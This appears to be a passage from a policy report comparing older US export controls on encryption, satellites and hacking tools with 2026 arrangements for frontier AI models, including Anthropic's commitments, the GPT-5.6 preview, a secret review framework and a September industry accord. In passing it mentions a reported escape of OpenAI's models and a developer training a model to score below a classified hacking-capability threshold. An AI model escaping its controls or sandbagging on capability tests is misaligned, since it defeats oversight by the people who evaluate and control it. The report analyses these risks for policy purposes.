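Filters on AI models have some of the same weakness, because customers notice them. Anthropic expected that blocked requests in Fable 5 would be "frustrating for users", and a competitor with looser filters could win them over. But Anthropic also has its own reasons to keep filters, since it could face lawsuits and another government order if someone used its model to attack a hospital. A software company in the 1990s had little to fear from a customer who used its encryption to hide a crime.

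### Computers, satellites and hacking tools

As the performance limits for computers rose, fewer sales needed a license or a notice to the government. Embargoes and end-use rules still applied, so a seller could not knowingly supply even an ordinary server to a nuclear weapons program without permission.

The ban on satellite sales to China outlasted the 2014 reform. It is easier to enforce than most export controls because satellites are few and expensive, and anyone can see where they are launched. Commerce also continued to license many other satellite exports, as the Departments of Defense and State had wanted.

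A company also can't use the 2021 license exception for hacking tools if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. A security tester in Boston may send software to the bank in Lisbon that hired her, but not to a customer who plans to read a rival's email. She can check that the bank has agreed to the test, but she can't see how the bank uses the software after she sends it.

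### Anthropic's promises to the government

No license requirement remained after Lutnick withdrew the June 2026 order, so the safeguards that followed the withdrawal are promises. Anthropic published four commitments on 30 June.

Anthropic said it would give officials early access to models that greatly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Officials could test both before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. The company also promised to quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and let officials test the fixes. It would share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them. Finally, it would provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary security standard.

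Anthropic said that the commitments combined existing work with new proposals, and it had already worked with American officials on testing before release for nearly two years. The commitments leave the company a good deal of discretion, because it did not say how many days of early access it would give, how soon it would report a bypass or how much computing power it would provide.

Officials can easily tell whether they received a model before its release, but they would find it much harder to know whether Anthropic had kept quiet about a bypass its own staff discovered. The company also opened a program for outside researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5. The program gives Anthropic more information but does not oblige it to publish the results.

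These promises are more binding than ordinary corporate pledges because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke them. In the same announcement, Anthropic called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Such rules would give customers more certainty and would also impose on Anthropic's competitors the duties it had already accepted.

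### The GPT-5.6 preview and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June 2026 it began a limited preview at the government's request, without a legal order. It told the government who its first partners were. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, so the restriction lasted 12 days.

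OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). No lasting condition on GPT-5.6 is publicly known, but the episode showed other developers that the government might expect to approve their releases too.

The June executive order had already described how a regular process could work. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to fall under the framework, give officials up to 30 days of access before release, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model early.

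The White House says it finished this framework on 1 August but has not published it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A British official who wants to test an American model before its release can't tell from any public document whether the developer is free to provide it.

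Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four government offices on 1 September to obtain the framework, its legal authority and a list of participating companies. Allen (2026) says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the framework concerns models whose developers do not release their code. If so, it leaves out open models, which officials have the least power to recall, and burdens developers who can still change or withdraw a model after release.

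Governments have some reason to keep tests of hacking ability secret, since a published test might help a developer train its model to score below the threshold and might describe useful attacks. Neither risk explains why officials would need to hide the list of participating companies, the time limits or the legal authority. In 2000 the Commerce Department published its encryption rules in full while keeping individual companies' submissions confidential.

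### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord was called "morally binding", which means no court could enforce it.

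The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

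A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, as businesses do with financial auditors, but financial auditors work under laws and common accounting standards. The accord calls for internal standards, so two developers could meet the same deadline with very different rules.

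The accord also addresses a different danger than the June order did. The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This would help prevent incidents like the escape of OpenAI's models, which the company disclosed in July, but would do little to stop a foreign intelligence officer from opening an account under a false name. The accord is therefore a poor substitute for an export control, even if every company keeps its promises.

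### How the safeguards compare

The table compares the main safeguards. A company can face penalties for ignoring a safeguard required by law, but if the safeguard rests on a promise, the government's main sanction against an AI developer is to send another letter like the one of 12 June.

| Safeguard | Legal force | Publicity | Cost to the exporter | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
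| Encryption reviews and reports | Law | Rules public, filings confidential | Paperwork, and a wait for some products | BIS |
| Embargoes and bans on named users | Law | Public | Screening customers, lost sales | BIS in part, since buyers can hide behind other companies |
| Ban on satellite sales to China | Law | Public | Lost sales | Almost anyone, since launches are visible |
| Key recovery, until 1999 | Condition for exporting strong products | Public | Redesigned products, lost customers | Officials, by examining the product |
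| Anthropic's commitments | Promise | Summary public | Staff, computing power, early access | Officials in part |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Government request | OpenAI announced it | 12 days of restricted sales | Officials, who knew the partners |
| August framework | Voluntary, according to the White House | Secret | Unknown; the order allowed for up to 30 days of early access | Unknown |
| September accord | Promise | Main terms public | Staff and auditors | Auditors hired by the companies |
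| Power to send another letter | Law, though its use on hosted models is disputed | Regulation public, letters private | Possibly all foreign sales | BIS |

The older safeguards are mostly public law, while the ones for AI are mostly promises or secret arrangements. This makes the AI safeguards quicker to set up and easier to adapt, but harder for a foreign customer to rely on. A Canadian company that bought a router in 2001 could read the rule that allowed the sale, but one that uses Fable 5 today can't read the whole arrangement that keeps the model available.

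The government's power to send a letter also burdens companies before officials use it. A developer planning a foreign launch has to consider that it could suddenly lose its foreign customers, and it may change the launch to avoid a dispute. Officials may therefore get much of what they want without sending a letter.

### Do reports and bans on named users last?

Reporting duties and bans on named users may be more likely to survive a relaxation than limits on capability. Reporting takes little effort, and a ban on a known weapons maker is easier to defend than a limit that cuts off every customer. The history of encryption seems to support this, because the government dropped limits on key length for most sales but kept embargoes and some reporting requirements.

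Bans have lasted better than other safeguards, though they change with foreign policy. The encryption rules of 2000 excluded seven countries, and by 2014 a similar opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed five. The government had changed its policy towards the other countries for reasons unrelated to encryption. Bans on individual companies also have a clear legal basis. BIS notes that the Export Control Reform Act specifically authorizes it to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten national security.

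But a ban can stay in force and still lose much of its effect. While the affiliates rule is suspended, for example, a subsidiary can often buy what its blacklisted parent can't. BIS can suspend such rules without asking for public comments first, which makes them as easy to loosen as to tighten.

Reporting duties have a weaker record. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut encryption reports in 2000, 2010 and 2021, and the notification duty for computers applied to fewer machines each time the performance threshold rose. Reports seem most useful to officials when they relax a control, because they can accept a report from exporters in place of a license. BIS did this again in November 2026, when it allowed exporters to send advanced chips to American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries without a license, as long as they meet "certain reporting requirements". Morrison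 Foerster explains that the duty to report falls on the exporter, so an unreported shipment would not qualify for the exclusion from licensing.

Some capability limits have survived relaxation. The US government gave up most limits on encryption key length but kept its limit for computers, raising it repeatedly and introducing a better measure of performance in 2006. The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software survived the 2017 revision unchanged. Limits seem to last when officials can measure a capability and are willing to update the threshold. However, a well-designed limit can still fall for political reasons. The 2025 entry for model weights had a threshold that would have updated automatically, but BIS removed the entry.

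The evidence therefore supports only part of the hypothesis. Bans on particular users and destinations usually last, reporting duties shrink, and capability limits are either raised or removed. These are a handful of American cases, some of which influenced each other, so they can at most suggest a pattern. Key recovery also suggests that a safeguard's effect on the product matters as much as whether it is a report, a ban or a limit.

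### Licensing without a statute

Critics across the political spectrum argue that the AI arrangements amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls them "a licensing system in disguise". The left-leaning Center for American Progress says the administration now decides which standards leading models must meet, who gets early access to the models and when companies may release them. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the order against Anthropic, the GPT-5.6 preview and the August framework together did.

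The main complaint in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) is that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. SmarterX identifies the essay's author as Dean Ball, the former AI adviser, who was about to join OpenAI. He had a stake in the subject, but critics without that connection made the same point. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of decisions about individual companies, and Transformer called the system arbitrary because officials acted only after a model's release.

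The GPT-5.6 preview is the critics' best evidence because OpenAI, too, waited for officials' approval. Before then, as Lee (2026) observed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the government might simply have been singling out Anthropic. Kessler's July warning to Congress that BIS had tools to limit the spread of models also connects the voluntary reviews directly to a legal penalty.

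Reddy says developers may feel they have no choice even without such a threat. The test of hacking ability is classified, so a company has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the partners who get early access, which gives cooperative companies a commercial advantage. He thinks a developer is unlikely to decline to take part and bet that the government would do nothing, given what happened to Anthropic.

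The administration replies that it has chosen cooperation over regulation. Robles reports that the vice president praised this approach when the accord was signed (*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The June order expressly rules out a mandatory license. Just Security says the President could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

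Developers are less protected than that prediction suggests. A court can strike down a license requirement, but a company that agrees to an informal request has little to challenge, and it may not want to sue an agency that can restrict its next model. Officials who expect to lose in court over a formal requirement have a reason to keep the arrangement informal.

The phrase "without a statute" is accurate for the reviews before release, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did cite a licensing statute, although lawyers dispute whether that statute covers hosted models. A letter about sending model weights to a Chinese military laboratory would have a much stronger legal basis.

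Supporters of government review argue that somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous release, which is a better argument than the claim that everything is voluntary. Several critics accept it. The Center for American Progress says the June order may have been legitimate, and according to Transformer, Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the planned government test as the foundation that a workable mandatory system would need. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sees the opposite problem in the September accord and sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

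Both criticisms can be right, because the accord leaves companies to supervise their own safety work while the letters and the August framework give officials broad discretion over releases. A developer might operate for months with almost no outside checks and then lose its foreign customers within hours.

The clearest test would be a developer refusing a government request and releasing its model anyway. If officials then did nothing, the system would be voluntary in practice, but if they sent a letter without any new evidence of danger, the critics would have been right. No leading developer is known to have tried this since June, which could be because the companies are content with the system or because they are afraid of it.

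The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the President a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule him. It worries that without such limits, a president could give his own party's campaign committee early access to a powerful model and secretly deny it to the other party. This scenario is hypothetical, but no published rule would prevent it.

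The encryption rules of 2000 had some of the features the critics want. A company could check the rules to see which products needed a review, and it could export to most private customers 30 days after submitting a product for review. A similar deadline for AI would let a developer release its model unless officials gave a written reason to stop it. Officials would find it harder to tell developers in advance which models needed a review, because the only test designed for that purpose is classified.
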